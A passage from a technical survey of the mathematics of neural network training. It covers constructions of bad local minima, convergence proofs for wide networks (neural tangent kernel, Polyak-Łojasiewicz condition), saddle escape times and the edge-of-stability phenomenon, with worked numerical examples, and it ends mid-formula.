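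The same steps prove a general theorem for one hidden layer with at least as many units as training examples. If the units' responses to the N examples span fewer than N dimensions, the responses of at least one unit can be reproduced by the others. Those units can take over its outgoing weight without changing any output. Its incoming weights can then be changed until its responses add a new dimension, and repeating this makes the responses span all N. Changing the outgoing weights alone can now fit the data exactly, and because the loss is convex in those weights, it falls along the straight line to the fit.

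Yun and colleagues report that Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna proved in 2018 that such networks have no bad valleys. Nguyen's paper on connected sublevel sets extends this conclusion to a class of deep networks with piecewise linear units, again when a layer has more units than there are training examples.

These theorems don't contradict the constructions of bad minima, because the theorems rule out only strict bad minima. At a strict local minimum every nearby point has a higher loss, so any path out has to start uphill. The bad minima of Yun and colleagues are not strict, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weight by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged. Each one lies on a plateau of equal loss, and the loss can decrease from some point on the plateau's edge.

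Gradient descent does not find that way down, because the gradient is zero everywhere on the plateau and two units would have to move a long way before the loss changed. Noise could in principle push the weights across the plateau, which is one reason bad minima matter more without noise. SGD noise generally persists at a bad minimum, but if a whole hidden layer is off for every example, each example's gradient is zero in that layer's incoming weights and biases and in all earlier layers, so mini-batch noise cannot switch the units back on.

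### Smooth nonlinearities

Straight segments make bad local minima easy to construct, but networks of smooth units can have them too. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2019) gives a counterexample to a 1995 theorem by Yu and Chen, which stated that every local minimum is global in a network with one hidden layer of at least N sigmoid units. Researchers had long thought that wide sigmoid networks had no bad local minima.

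Yun and colleagues had already found a small counterexample for smooth units. It has three examples, with inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) and answers 0, 0 and 1, and a network with two hidden units. The third input lies halfway between the other two, so a linear function fits the data badly. For sigmoid, tanh and several other units, the network has a local minimum where its outputs match those of linear regression and the squared errors again add up to 2/3, even though other weights fit the data exactly. The network has nine weights for three examples but only two hidden units, so the counterexample does not cover wide layers.

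Ding and colleagues' main theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth and width with squared loss, provided that the last hidden layer has at least two units and the nonlinearity's value, slope and curvature are all non-zero at some point. For almost every choice of three or more inputs, they construct target outputs for which the loss has a bad local minimum.

The construction places every unit's input close to the point where the nonlinearity curves. To second order, a small change to the weights can then alter the outputs only by adding multiples of a constant, of the input coordinates and of products of two coordinates, and the weights fix the signs of some of the product terms. Ding and colleagues choose the training targets so that the errors are perpendicular to the constant and the coordinates, and so that the allowed products can only increase the loss. No small change to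 the weights can then lower the loss, however many units the network has.

These conditions are restrictive. The constant, the coordinates and the products must be linearly independent. For inputs with d numbers, there are d²/2 + 3d/2 + 1 of them, so the dataset must have at least that many examples. That means more than 4.7 million examples for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 numbers each, and 308,505 for MNIST images, which have 784. With 50,000 examples, the theorem covers inputs of at most 314 numbers. Ding and colleagues regard the requirement as mild because practical datasets can have more examples than d².

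For given inputs, the answers also form a set of measure zero, so a random set of answers would miss them. A second theorem removes this restriction, but only for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and a single number as input. These networks have bad minima for a set of answers with positive measure, even when the hidden layer has as many units as there are examples.

As Ding and colleagues argue, specially chosen target outputs are enough to refute the theorems they address, which claim that no bad minimum exists whatever the target outputs are. They don't show that bad minima exist for the labels of a real dataset. The constructions include fully connected sigmoid networks of the kind Nguyen and Hein's theorem covers, but that theorem's target outputs are class labels, which the constructions don't cover.

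Very small datasets give the opposite result. Ding and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden unit, trained on one example, has no bad minima unless the nonlinearity equals zero at one of its own local minima or maxima. Sun and colleagues' nonlinearity, (z − 1)²/8, equals zero at its minimum, z = 1. Adding 0.01 to it removes every bad minimum.

In practice this changes less than it seems, because the slope in a at the former bad minimum (1, 1) is now about 0.02. Gradient flow takes about 50 units of time to bring a down to zero, and the loss curve looks almost flat. A similar theorem holds for two training examples and a narrower class of nonlinearities, but with three or more examples, bad minima exist for almost all nonlinearities. Ding and colleagues had conjectured that there would be none, and found the counterexample when their proof failed for three examples.

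### Strict minima with unlimited data

The no-valley theorems require at least as many units as training examples, so they don't apply when the examples are unlimited. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) studies this case, using the squared error averaged over Gaussian inputs as the loss. The targets come from a fixed teacher network, the sum of k ReLU units whose weight vectors are perpendicular and of length one. A student network, the sum of n ReLU units, is trained to match the teacher. Neither network has output weights or biases. When n is at least k, the student can match the teacher perfectly.

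They ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each pair of sizes up to 20 and used exact computer arithmetic to verify where the failed runs had stopped. Suppose the gradient at such a point has length at most ε, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue is λ and the third derivatives are at most B. Then the loss at distance t in any direction is higher than at the point itself by at least

−εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6.

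When ε is tiny and λ is not, this is positive for some small t. The loss is then higher everywhere on a small sphere than at its centre, so there must be a local minimum inside. In every verified case, the minimum was within 2 × 10⁻⁶ of the stopping point, and its loss was too far above zero for it to be global. These minima are strict. The table shows the share of starts that ended in one.

| Teacher's units | Student of the same size | Student with one extra unit |
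|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 18% |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

They found no bad minima with two or more extra units. But a thousand runs can easily miss an outcome with a probability of 0.1 or 0.2%. The last column also rises so steeply that larger teachers may well need more than two extra units.

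The minima have a regular structure. In the smallest case, where the student and teacher have six units each, five student units nearly match five of the teacher's. The sixth points away from the remaining teacher unit, and the other five each lean slightly towards that unit to make up for the error. Huang and colleagues show that such minima fall into families according to how many student units point the wrong way, and that each family has its own loss, so the final losses of many runs cluster at a few separate levels. With 17 units each, 27.52% of runs ended with one unit pointing the wrong way, 29.05% with two, 18.94% with three and 7.55% with four.

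One extra student unit eliminated the family with a single wrong unit. At this width, 2.10%, 10.83% and 8.99% of runs still ended in the families with two, three and four wrong units. These families and the successful runs account for only 81% of the total. With two extra units, only 0.36% of runs ended in any of the bad families. The surviving minima are new arrangements that exist only in the wider network, not copies of the smaller network's minima with an idle unit added.

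To see why extra units help, Huang and colleagues started from the smaller network's bad minima and added a little random noise to the weights. When the student and teacher had the same width, gradient descent returned to the minimum. When the student had an extra unit, gradient descent moved away, because the unit added a downhill direction that the smaller network lacked.

Extra units make a good solution easier to find, but the landscape around it loses its bowl shape. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, prove that when the student and teacher networks have the same width, the loss curves upward in every direction around each global minimum. Once the student has even one extra unit, the loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of a global minimum. Local convexity near the solutions is therefore a poor guide to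 whether training will succeed.

### A bad minimum at every width

Safran and Shamir conjectured that the loss landscape they studied might have no bad minima with enough extra units. The analogous claim is false for a related problem. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, give a teacher with three ReLU units and two-dimensional Gaussian inputs for which the loss has a bad local minimum at every student width of three or more. The teacher's weight vectors have length one and point at 0°, 150° and 240°. This problem differs from Safran and Shamir's in that the teacher's vectors are not all perpendicular to each other and the student also trains its output weights.

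At width three the minimum is strict. For larger widths, Zimmermann and colleagues replace one unit with several copies that point in the same direction and share its output weight. This leaves the function unchanged but lets the copies turn in different directions. The loss rises when they do, so the point is still a minimum. It is now flat, because the copies can exchange output weight without changing the loss. Extra units turn some of Safran and Shamir's minima into saddle points because, in those cases, the loss falls when the copies turn apart.

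This result is stronger than the constructions in which a ReLU network acts linearly on the data, because a Gaussian distribution has no gaps where the network's bends could fall without affecting its outputs on the data. Without biases, every unit is active on half of all inputs. For inputs in three or more dimensions, Zimmermann and colleagues prove that any local minimum with an unused unit, one whose output weight is zero, is an exact fit.

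They also show that a small change to the architecture removes such minima. The change is a skip connection, which adds a learned linear function of the input directly to the output. A ReLU is the sum of a symmetric part and a linear part, ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2. The loss of the plain network correspondingly splits into

(loss of the symmetric parts) + ⅛ ‖Σ sᵢwᵢ − Σ tₖvₖ‖²,

where wᵢ and vₖ are the directions of the student's and teacher's units and sᵢ and tₖ are their strengths. The second term measures how badly the linear parts match. With a skip connection, the student can make it zero whatever its units are doing, so only the first term is left. The main theorem states that if the teacher's strengths are positive and its directions lie in a plane, and if the student is at least as wide as the teacher, then every local minimum with non-negative student strengths is an exact fit.

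So in the three-unit example, the bad minimum exists because the linear parts don't match. But the theorem does not cover minima at which some student strengths are negative, and Zimmermann and colleagues only conjecture that it holds for teachers whose directions do not lie in a plane. For finite data, they can rule out only minima that are lowest within a fixed distance, and only if the sample resembles the Gaussian distribution closely enough, so minima that are lowest only within a shorter distance could still exist. The theorem also doesn't explain why ResNets are easy to train, because its skip runs from input to output of a network with one hidden layer, while ResNets have many short skips between layers.

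### How likely is training to end in one?

A proof that bad minima exist does not show how likely training is to reach them. Safran and Shamir proved that bad minima exist for some network sizes, and the share of training runs that ended in one ranged from 0.1% to 94% across those sizes.

For the linear minima of ReLU networks, one can at least calculate how often training starts in a region where the network is linear on the data. In the three-example problem, suppose that each unit's incoming weight and bias are independent standard Gaussians. A unit is on for all three inputs with probability 0.426 and off for all three with the same probability. The network can fit the data only if at least one unit bends between the examples. No unit bends there in 62% of starts with three units, 20% with ten, and about one in nine million with a hundred.

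These probabilities show that bad minima can exist at every width while the share of random starts in the region around them becomes negligible as width grows. They are not the chances of ending in a bad minimum, because training moves the bends and can push them into or out of the range of the data.

Standard practice with images makes such a start even less likely. Researchers usually shift the inputs so that each coordinate averages zero over the training set, and start all biases at zero. The input to a first-layer unit is then a weighted sum of these coordinates, so it also averages zero and cannot be positive for every image or negative for every image. Batch normalisation without a learned shift, which Liao and Poggio used, enforces this throughout training if it comes directly before the ReLU. No filter can then be on everywhere or off everywhere, so the simplest constructions of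 bad minima do not work. Other constructions might work, but the theorems above do not cover batch normalisation.

Changing the starting weights can lead gradient descent to bad local minima. In *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019), Goldblum, Geiping and colleagues proved that such minima are widespread in neural network loss landscapes and used their theory to find examples. The low training loss of Geiping and colleagues' full-batch runs on CIFAR-10 is therefore evidence about the starting weights and the path from them, not evidence that the landscape has no bad minima. A theorem that explains the low loss has to analyse that path.

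## When is gradient descent proved to reach zero training loss?

With the squared loss, a condition on the Jacobian along the training path is enough to guarantee success, whatever the landscape looks like elsewhere. Let r again list the gaps between the network's outputs and the correct answers, and take L = ½‖r‖² as the loss, so that the gradient is Jᵀr. Under gradient flow the weights move at the rate −Jᵀr. The outputs change at J times that rate, and the answers are fixed, so

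dr/dt = −JJᵀr = −Kr.

From here on, K stands for the matrix JJᵀ and no longer for the number of weights. It has one row and one column for each output on the training set, and each entry measures how much a step that corrects one output also changes another. The loss changes at the rate −rᵀKr. If every eigenvalue of K is at least m, then rᵀKr is at least m‖r‖², which equals 2mL, so

L(t) ≤ exp(−2mt) L(0)

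for as long as the eigenvalues stay above m. Noise plays no part in this argument.

The smallest eigenvalue of K limits how quickly the loss approaches zero. For example, if two training images are so similar that K has diagonal entries of 1 and off-diagonal entries of 0.9, its eigenvalues are 1.9, for the average of the two errors, and 0.1, for their difference. If the network starts with an error of 1 on the first image and none on the second, the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.21 by time 1 but doesn't reach 0.0001 until about time 39. If the images were unrelated, so that the off-diagonal entries were zero, the loss would reach 0.0001 by about time 4.

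If the network has fewer weights than outputs on the training set, as Liao and Poggio's does, K always has zero eigenvalues and the bound is useless. The rest of the theory therefore concerns larger networks, where the main difficulty is that K changes during training.

### Why width keeps K nearly constant

A wider version of the two-weight network shows how width helps. It has p hidden units, and its output is (a₁b₁ + … + a_p b_p)/√p. The single training example still has input 1 and answer 1. Every a starts at 1, half of the b's start at 1 and the other half start at −1, so the output starts at 0 and the loss at 0.5. K is a single number, the average of aᵢ² + bᵢ² over the units, and it starts at 2 at every width.

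Solving gradient flow exactly for this network shows that K ends at 2√(1 + 1/p), which is 2.45 with two units, 2.01 with a hundred and 2.0001 with ten thousand. The largest change in any weight is 39%, 5% and 0.5% respectively. Weights change less in a wide network because small changes across many units add up to the required change in the output. The whole weight vector moves about 0.7 at any width, while its length is 141 with ten thousand units. Since K never drops below 2, the loss is at most 0.5 exp(−4t), which is below 0.01 by time 1.

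Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that in the limit of infinite width, K does not change over any finite training time. They named the limiting K the neural tangent kernel. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, and this one is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output at those inputs. With K fixed, the network trains like a model that is linear in its weights, which researchers call lazy training.

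The extension to finite widths came from Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units with Gaussian starting weights, and random output weights of 1 or −1 that stay fixed (a variant trains both layers). For such a network, the entry of K for two inputs is their inner product times the share of units that are on for both. K therefore changes only when units switch on or off. With n examples, the proof goes as follows:

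1. At the start, K is close to its infinite-width limit. The smallest eigenvalue λ₀ of that limit is positive if no two inputs are parallel.
2. Few units start close to switching. As long as no unit's weights have moved further than a distance of order λ₀/n², the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above λ₀/2.
3. While it does, the loss decays exponentially. The gradients therefore fade quickly, and no unit's weights travel further than about n/(λ₀√p) in total, where p is the width.
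4. In a wide enough network this distance is smaller than λ₀/n². The weights never get far enough to spoil K, so the decay continues forever.

Comparing the two distances gives a width of order n⁶/λ₀⁴, which is also enough for full-batch gradient descent with a step size of order λ₀/n². Du and colleagues also trained such networks on 1,000 random points with random labels. Wider networks trained faster, fewer of their units switched, and their weights stayed closer to the start.

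### How much width the proofs need

Two groups extended the argument to deep networks within weeks of each other. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2018) covers networks with smooth nonlinearities trained on squared loss. In a plain deep network, the paper's bound on errors in K can grow by a constant factor per layer. If that factor is 2, the bound grows about a billionfold over thirty layers. In a residual network with H layers, each layer adds only a small correction of relative size 1/H, so the factor is about 1 + 1/H per layer and the total stays below 2.72. The required width is exponential in depth for plain networks and polynomial in depth for residual networks, including convolutional ones.

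Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, cover deep ReLU networks, including convolutional and residual ones, and avoid the exponential dependence on depth even without residual connections. They require only that the training inputs lie some minimum distance apart. They object that the widths Du and colleagues require depend on the smallest eigenvalue of a complicated matrix, and that this eigenvalue could be extremely small. Du and colleagues reply that the settings differ too much for a fair comparison. Both have a point, since the polynomials in Allen-Zhu and colleagues' theorem are so large that they doubt it can be used directly in practice.

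Later proofs require smaller networks. *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Zou and Gu, 2019) reduced a requirement that had reached the order of n²⁴. *Towards moderate overparameterization* (2019) requires on the order of n² weights for one hidden layer. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (Kawaguchi and Huang, 2019) requires a number of weights proportional to n, and *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (Bombari, Amani and Mondelli, 2022) requires the same up to logarithmic factors. The last column below ignores constants, logarithms, depth and the smallest eigenvalue, so the true requirements are larger.

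| Proof | Network | Size needed | For 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues, by Du and colleagues' count | deep, ReLU | n³⁰ units per layer | 10¹⁴¹ units |
| Du and colleagues | one hidden layer, ReLU | n⁶ units | 1.6 × 10²⁸ units |
| Du and colleagues | deep residual, smooth | n⁴ units per layer | 6 × 10¹⁸ units |
| *Towards moderate overparameterization* | one hidden layer | n² weights | 2.5 billion weights |
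| Bombari and colleagues | deep | n weights, √n units | 50,000 weights, 224 units |

For the logistic loss (cross-entropy with two classes), the width can be smaller still. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) reports that Ji and Telgarsky showed a width growing only as a power of log n is enough. Their proof uses a scaling property of two-layer ReLU networks that deep networks lack.

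The early theorems therefore deserve the criticism in *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization* (2022) that the theory's widths are large polynomials that do not match real architectures. The later theorems deserve it less, at least on size, because ResNet-18's 11 million weights are well over 50,000, or even 500,000.

### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition

The kernel argument works because the gradient cannot be small while the loss is large. In general form, this is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition,

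½‖∇L‖² ≥ μ(L − L*),

where L* is the lowest achievable loss and μ is a positive constant. It implies that every critical point is a global minimum and that gradient flow closes the gap to L* at least as fast as exp(−2μt). For the squared loss with an exact fit available, ‖∇L‖² equals rᵀKr, so the condition holds with μ = m wherever the eigenvalues of K are at least m. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove an inequality of this kind in a region around the random start, which therefore contains no critical point with positive loss.

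The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition does not require convexity, which usually fails in overparameterised networks even close to a solution. The minima of a convex function form a convex set, but the minima of the two-weight loss form the curve ab = 1, and the loss is positive on the straight line between any two nearby points on one branch. With the loss halved, ½‖∇L‖² = (a² + b²)L, so the condition holds with μ = 1 wherever a² + b² is at least 1. That region contains the entire curve of solutions and excludes only the area around the saddle at the origin.

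Liu, Zhu and Belkin built a general account of overparameterised systems on this observation. According to *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026), they showed that such systems satisfy the condition outside certain singular regions. The condition has to hold only near the start. Where it holds, √L falls by at least √(μ/2) for each unit of distance gradient flow travels, so the path's length is at most √(2L(0)/μ). If the condition holds in a ball of that radius around the start, the path ends at a solution inside the ball. In the p-unit example, L(0) is 0.5 and μ is 2, which gives a radius of 0.71, almost exactly the distance the weights of a wide network travel.

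Cross-entropy needs separate treatment because its slope shrinks toward zero as the loss does. The squared slope is 0.23 times the loss at a margin of 1, but only 0.00005 times the loss at a margin of 10. No positive μ therefore keeps the squared slope above μ times the loss at every margin, and the loss eventually falls like 1/t instead of exponentially. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches 100% training accuracy with cross-entropy, but they do not claim exponential decay. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) proves exponential decay for losses that satisfy a Polyak-Łojasiewicz-type condition in the network's outputs, and shows that the weights stay within a fixed distance of their starting values.

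Adding units does not always speed up training, either. *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* (2023) studies several units that learn to imitate one. It proves that the loss after T steps is at most a multiple of 1/T³, whereas a single learning unit would converge exponentially. The loss still goes to zero, but no fixed μ holds all the way to the solution. The theorem also requires starting weights scaled down by a factor of n⁴²²⁶, where n is the number of learning units. With two learning units, that factor is about 10¹²⁷², and ordinary computer arithmetic would round such weights to zero.

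### Infinitely many units that do move

In the kernel limit, the weights barely move because the output is divided by the square root of the width. Dividing by the width instead gives a different limit. In the p-unit example, the weights of half the units then grow by 55% and the weights of the other half shrink by 36%, regardless of the number of units.

In the mean-field regime, a two-layer network has infinitely many units and is described by the distribution of their weights. The output is an average over that distribution, so a loss that is convex in the output is also convex in the distribution. Convexity alone doesn't guarantee that gradient flow reaches a global minimum, because gradient flow can only change each unit's weights continuously and cannot make them jump to new values.

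Chizat and Bach proved in 2018 that, under technical conditions, gradient flow still ends at a global minimum if it converges and the starting distribution has units in every direction. Roughly, if the limit were not a global minimum, adding a unit pointing in some direction would lower the loss. Some units already point almost that way, and the flow would make them grow, so it could not have converged.

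The theorem does not specify how many units are enough or how long training takes. Du and colleagues also write, in their paper on two-layer networks, that the argument is only formal for ReLU units, and in their paper on deep networks, that the number of units required may be exponential.

A small experiment in *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* suggests that finite-width networks do better than that. It trains two-layer ReLU networks with two-dimensional inputs to imitate a smaller network, using SGD with fresh examples and small steps. With 100 or 1,000 units, all the learned units lined up with the target's. With five units, still more than the target had, training could miss the global minimum, but 20 were enough. The paper leaves open why 20 units suffice.

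### Avoiding saddles, and how long it takes

A third approach starts from a theorem that every local minimum is global and every saddle is strict. Lee and colleagues' theorem then rules out convergence to a saddle from almost every random start, so gradient descent can only converge to a global minimum. Networks often violate both assumptions, as the constructed bad minima and the saddle of (abc − 1)² show. Training can still succeed when some saddles are not strict. Zimmermann and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Tinaz and colleagues in which a ReLU network with such saddles learns a linear target at an exponential rate.

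Even where both premises hold, an "almost surely" guarantee doesn't limit how long gradient descent takes. It usually escapes a single strict saddle quickly, as in the two-weight example. But *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Jin and colleagues, 2017) constructs a smooth function with a chain of saddles, where time spent near one makes the next harder to leave.

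A simplified version has one weight for each saddle. At every saddle, the loss curves downward in that saddle's weight and upward in the weights of all later saddles, so gradient descent shrinks the later weights while the current one grows. Suppose each weight starts at 0.1 and must reach 1, and each step enlarges the current weight by 10% and shrinks the later ones by 10%. Gradient descent then takes about 24 steps to pass the first saddle, 51 to pass the second, 107 to pass the third and 34 million to pass the twentieth.

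A random push of size 0.001 on arrival at each saddle would let gradient descent escape in about 73 steps, however late the saddle comes in the chain. Du and colleagues' two-layer paper lists proofs that gradient descent with added noise finds a global minimum in polynomial time on functions with no bad minima and only strict saddles. This is the strongest theoretical case for noise in this debate. However, the chain is a specially constructed function, not the loss of a network, and the CIFAR-10 runs show no sign of ever longer waits.

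### Results that relax the conditions

Two proofs from 2026 do not require the weights to stay near their starting values, but neither guarantees zero loss. *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) allows any width, depth, starting weights and dataset, but requires smooth nonlinearities and a step size that shrinks as the weights or the loss grow. Under these conditions, for a network with H layers, the smallest squared gradient norm over T steps is at most a constant times 1/T^(1/H).

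This guarantee concerns the gradient, so training could still end at a bad minimum. The guaranteed convergence is also slow, because making the bound ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many steps with four layers. For a four-layer network with CIFAR-sized inputs, the formula gives a step size of at most about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Mu and Klabjan replaced the formula's constants with a tunable number and used batches of 512, so they tested how the step size should scale, not the theorem.

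In one of those experiments, a two-layer network with shared weights stopped improving at a higher loss than the deeper networks. Over 1,000 epochs its weights kept growing while the loss hardly changed, and Mu and Klabjan suspect that it was heading for a critical point at infinity. Gradient descent also heads for a critical point at infinity on the outer slopes of Nguyen's curve from the first section.

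Wang's theorem comes closer to guaranteeing zero loss. It covers networks built from convolutions, attention, normalisation (including batch normalisation) and residual connections, provided the nonlinearities are smooth enough. For almost every starting point, the smallest eigenvalue of K is positive at every step of gradient descent, so the loss keeps falling until the gradient is below a chosen threshold. But the eigenvalue can shrink towards zero during training. Wang also proves that any critical point outside a set of zero volume is a global minimum, but notes that gradient descent could still approach a critical point inside that set. Nguyen and Hein's theorem has the same gap.

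Wang's width condition applies to only one layer, but in the main example that layer needs more than nd units, where n is the number of training examples and d is the data dimension. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. Mu and Klabjan call the condition "highly unrealistic", though the required width is far below n⁴.

Other recent work restricts the data instead. According to Mu and Klabjan, Chatterjee (2026) proves convergence to zero loss for networks of any size when the inputs have at least as many coordinates as there are examples. CIFAR-10 doesn't meet this condition because it has far more examples than coordinates. Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025) study gradient flow in shallow ReLU networks on weakly interacting data, a condition that is also easier to meet with few examples in many dimensions.

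### How well the proofs fit trained convolutional networks

In networks wide enough for the zero-loss theorems to apply, gradient descent doesn't need noise to reach zero training loss, because no obstacle lies between the start and a nearby solution. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove nearly the same result for full-batch gradient descent and for SGD, though the SGD version needs slightly more steps.

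Ordinary convolutional networks are not in that regime. ResNet-18 has at most 512 filters per layer, while the convolutional theorem of Du, Lee and colleagues requires on the order of n⁴. Lazy training also leaves out feature learning, in which hidden layers come to respond to useful patterns in the data. Mu and Klabjan cite several studies in which networks held close to their starting weights perform worse than networks trained normally. A proof that relies on the weights staying near their starting values cannot explain why training succeeds when they move far away.

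The main condition in the proofs may also hold outside the region where anyone has proved it. Allen-Zhu and colleagues examined the loss around six points between epochs 5 and 160 of an SGD run training VGG-19 on CIFAR-10. The weights had left the region the theorem covers, but the gradient was still large enough to follow, and a gradient step still lowered the loss. They plotted only two directions around each point, and the run used mini-batches, so this supports the condition but doesn't establish it for full-batch training.

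The number of steps is just as far from practice. With the step size in the two-layer theorem, cutting the loss by a factor of 2.7 on 50,000 examples would take roughly 20 billion steps, since λ₀ is at most ½ for inputs of length one. Geiping and colleagues' full-batch runs needed only 3,000 steps. Their step sizes sometimes raised the loss, whereas the convergence proofs for full-batch gradient descent rely on steps small enough to lower it every time.

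## How does the step size limit where gradient descent can settle?

The convergence proofs need small steps because gradient descent overshoots when the loss curves too sharply for its step size. The simplest example is a loss with one weight, L(w) = ½λw², which has curvature λ everywhere and a minimum at zero. Its gradient is λw, so one step of size h gives

w(t+1) = (1 − hλ) w(t).

If the curvature λ is 20 and the step size h is 0.09, each step multiplies the weight w by −0.8, so w jumps across the minimum but lands 20% closer to it. If h is 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and each jump takes w further away. Gradient descent can settle at the minimum only if the curvature is below 2/h.

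With many weights, the same calculation applies near a minimum along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so whether gradient descent can settle there depends on the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness. It cannot settle if the sharpness is above 2/h, except from the rare starting points from which it lands exactly on the minimum.

The two-weight loss (ab − 1)² is minimised along the curve ab = 1, where the sharpness is 2(a² + b²). With step size h, only solutions with a² + b² below 1/h are stable, so the limit is 10 at h = 0.1. At (3, 1/3), a² + b² is about 9.1, and each step shrinks a small error by 18%. At (4, 1/4), a² + b² is about 16.1, and each step more than doubles a small error.

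When gradient descent starts at (4, 0.26), the loss rises from 0.0016 to 33 by the seventh step, then drops to 0.02 on the eighth. The weights then converge to about (0.73, 1.38), where the sharpness is only 4.8. Gradient flow from the same start would end almost exactly at (4, 1/4).

Gradient flow conserves a² − b², but a finite step multiplies it by 1 − 4h²r², where r = 1 − ab is the remaining error. The overshoots in this run therefore bring a² and b² closer together without any noise, and points on the solution curve where a² and b² are closer have lower sharpness.

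### Sharpness climbs to the limit

The sharpness limit matters in practice because full-batch gradient descent usually reaches it, as Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. Their main example is a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared loss. At a step size of 2/600, the limit is 600. The sharpness rose almost throughout training but stayed below the limit until the network reached 99% training accuracy. Cohen and colleagues call this rise progressive sharpening.

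At the larger step size of 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 200 partway through training. The weights began to oscillate along the most sharply curved direction, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. A quadratic approximation of the loss predicts divergence from there, and training did diverge quickly when the researchers switched to running gradient descent on that approximation instead of the real loss.

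On the real loss, training carried on. The sharpness hovered at or just above 200, while the loss went up and down over short stretches and fell over long ones. This regime is the edge of stability. (The jumps in the loss that Geiping and colleagues suppressed by clipping gradients look like the same phenomenon.)

The step size seems to hold the sharpness down. In another run, the researchers cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped rising at the new limit of 300.

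They then trained three standard convolutional networks on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They also approximated gradient flow for each network to find out how far the sharpness would rise without a limit.

| | VGG with batch normalisation | VGG without it | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness at the start | 6.38 | 0.64 | 1.07 |
| Highest sharpness under gradient flow | 2,227.6 | 2,461.8 | 760.6 |
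| Training accuracy when gradient flow stopped | 99% | 37.1% | 43.2% |
| Steps to that accuracy at a stable step size | at least 16,622 | at least 9,876 | at least 26,923 |
| Steps to that accuracy at a larger step size | 329 | 355 | 99 |
| Larger step size | 0.16 | 0.16 | 2.0 |

For the first network, a step size must be below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009, to be stable throughout. Gradient flow took about 15 units of time to reach 99%, and a step of size h covers h units, which gives the 16,622 steps at that limit. (The paper gives the end time of that run as both 15.66 and 14.91, and the calculation uses 14.91.) A step size of 0.16 was about 50 times faster.

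At the larger step sizes, all three networks reached 99% training accuracy, in 329, 1,782 and 807 steps. These are plain full-batch runs at a fixed step size on the original images, so they are more direct evidence that full-batch training can fit CIFAR-10 than the elaborate recipes of Geiping and colleagues. Like Geiping and colleagues, the researchers applied batch normalisation over fixed groups of images, in this case 1,000 at a time.

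Cohen and colleagues saw the same pattern in eleven small networks with different nonlinearities and types of pooling, in a Transformer trained on text, and in deep linear networks. They also list exceptions:

- With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually falls near the end of training. The curvature of the loss for a two-class example is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. It drops from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99.
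- In shallow or wide networks, or on easy data, the sharpness may rise very little, so stable step sizes can be perfectly practical. This fits the theory of very wide networks, in which the curvature hardly changes during training.
- With ReLU units, the sharpness sometimes levels off a little below 2/h, perhaps because units switch on or off within a step.
- With batch normalisation and very small steps, the sharpness at the weights themselves can level off below 2/h while the sharpness between one step and the next reaches the limit.

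For the three large networks, they estimated the sharpness from only 5,000 of the 50,000 images.

Progressive sharpening is not universal either. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained small networks on CIFAR-10 for 200,000 steps with step sizes from 10⁻⁷ up to about 1. The sharpness fell below its starting value at the smallest step sizes, rose at intermediate ones, and followed the 1/h rule at the largest. But 200,000 steps of 10⁻⁷ cover only 0.02 units of gradient-flow time, and the loss had hardly moved. The fall in sharpness may only reflect the very start of training, where Cohen and colleagues also sometimes saw a dip. The runs also used batches of 4,096 images, not the full dataset.

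### Why the swings do not grow forever

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain the edge of stability with one more term in the expansion of the gradient than the usual analysis keeps. Suppose the weights are a distance x from the valley floor along the most sharply curved direction. The gradient then contains the extra term

½x²∇S,

where S is the sharpness and ∇S the direction in which it increases fastest. Because x is squared, the term has the same sign on both sides of the valley, so successive swings do not cancel it. A descent step moves against it and so reduces the sharpness. Put another way, weights that bounce between the valley's walls sit about ½Sx² above the floor, and for a given swing this height is smaller where the valley is wider.

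Let y be the sharpness minus 2/h. In a simplified form, the swings and the sharpness then follow

x(t+1) = −(1 + hy) x(t),
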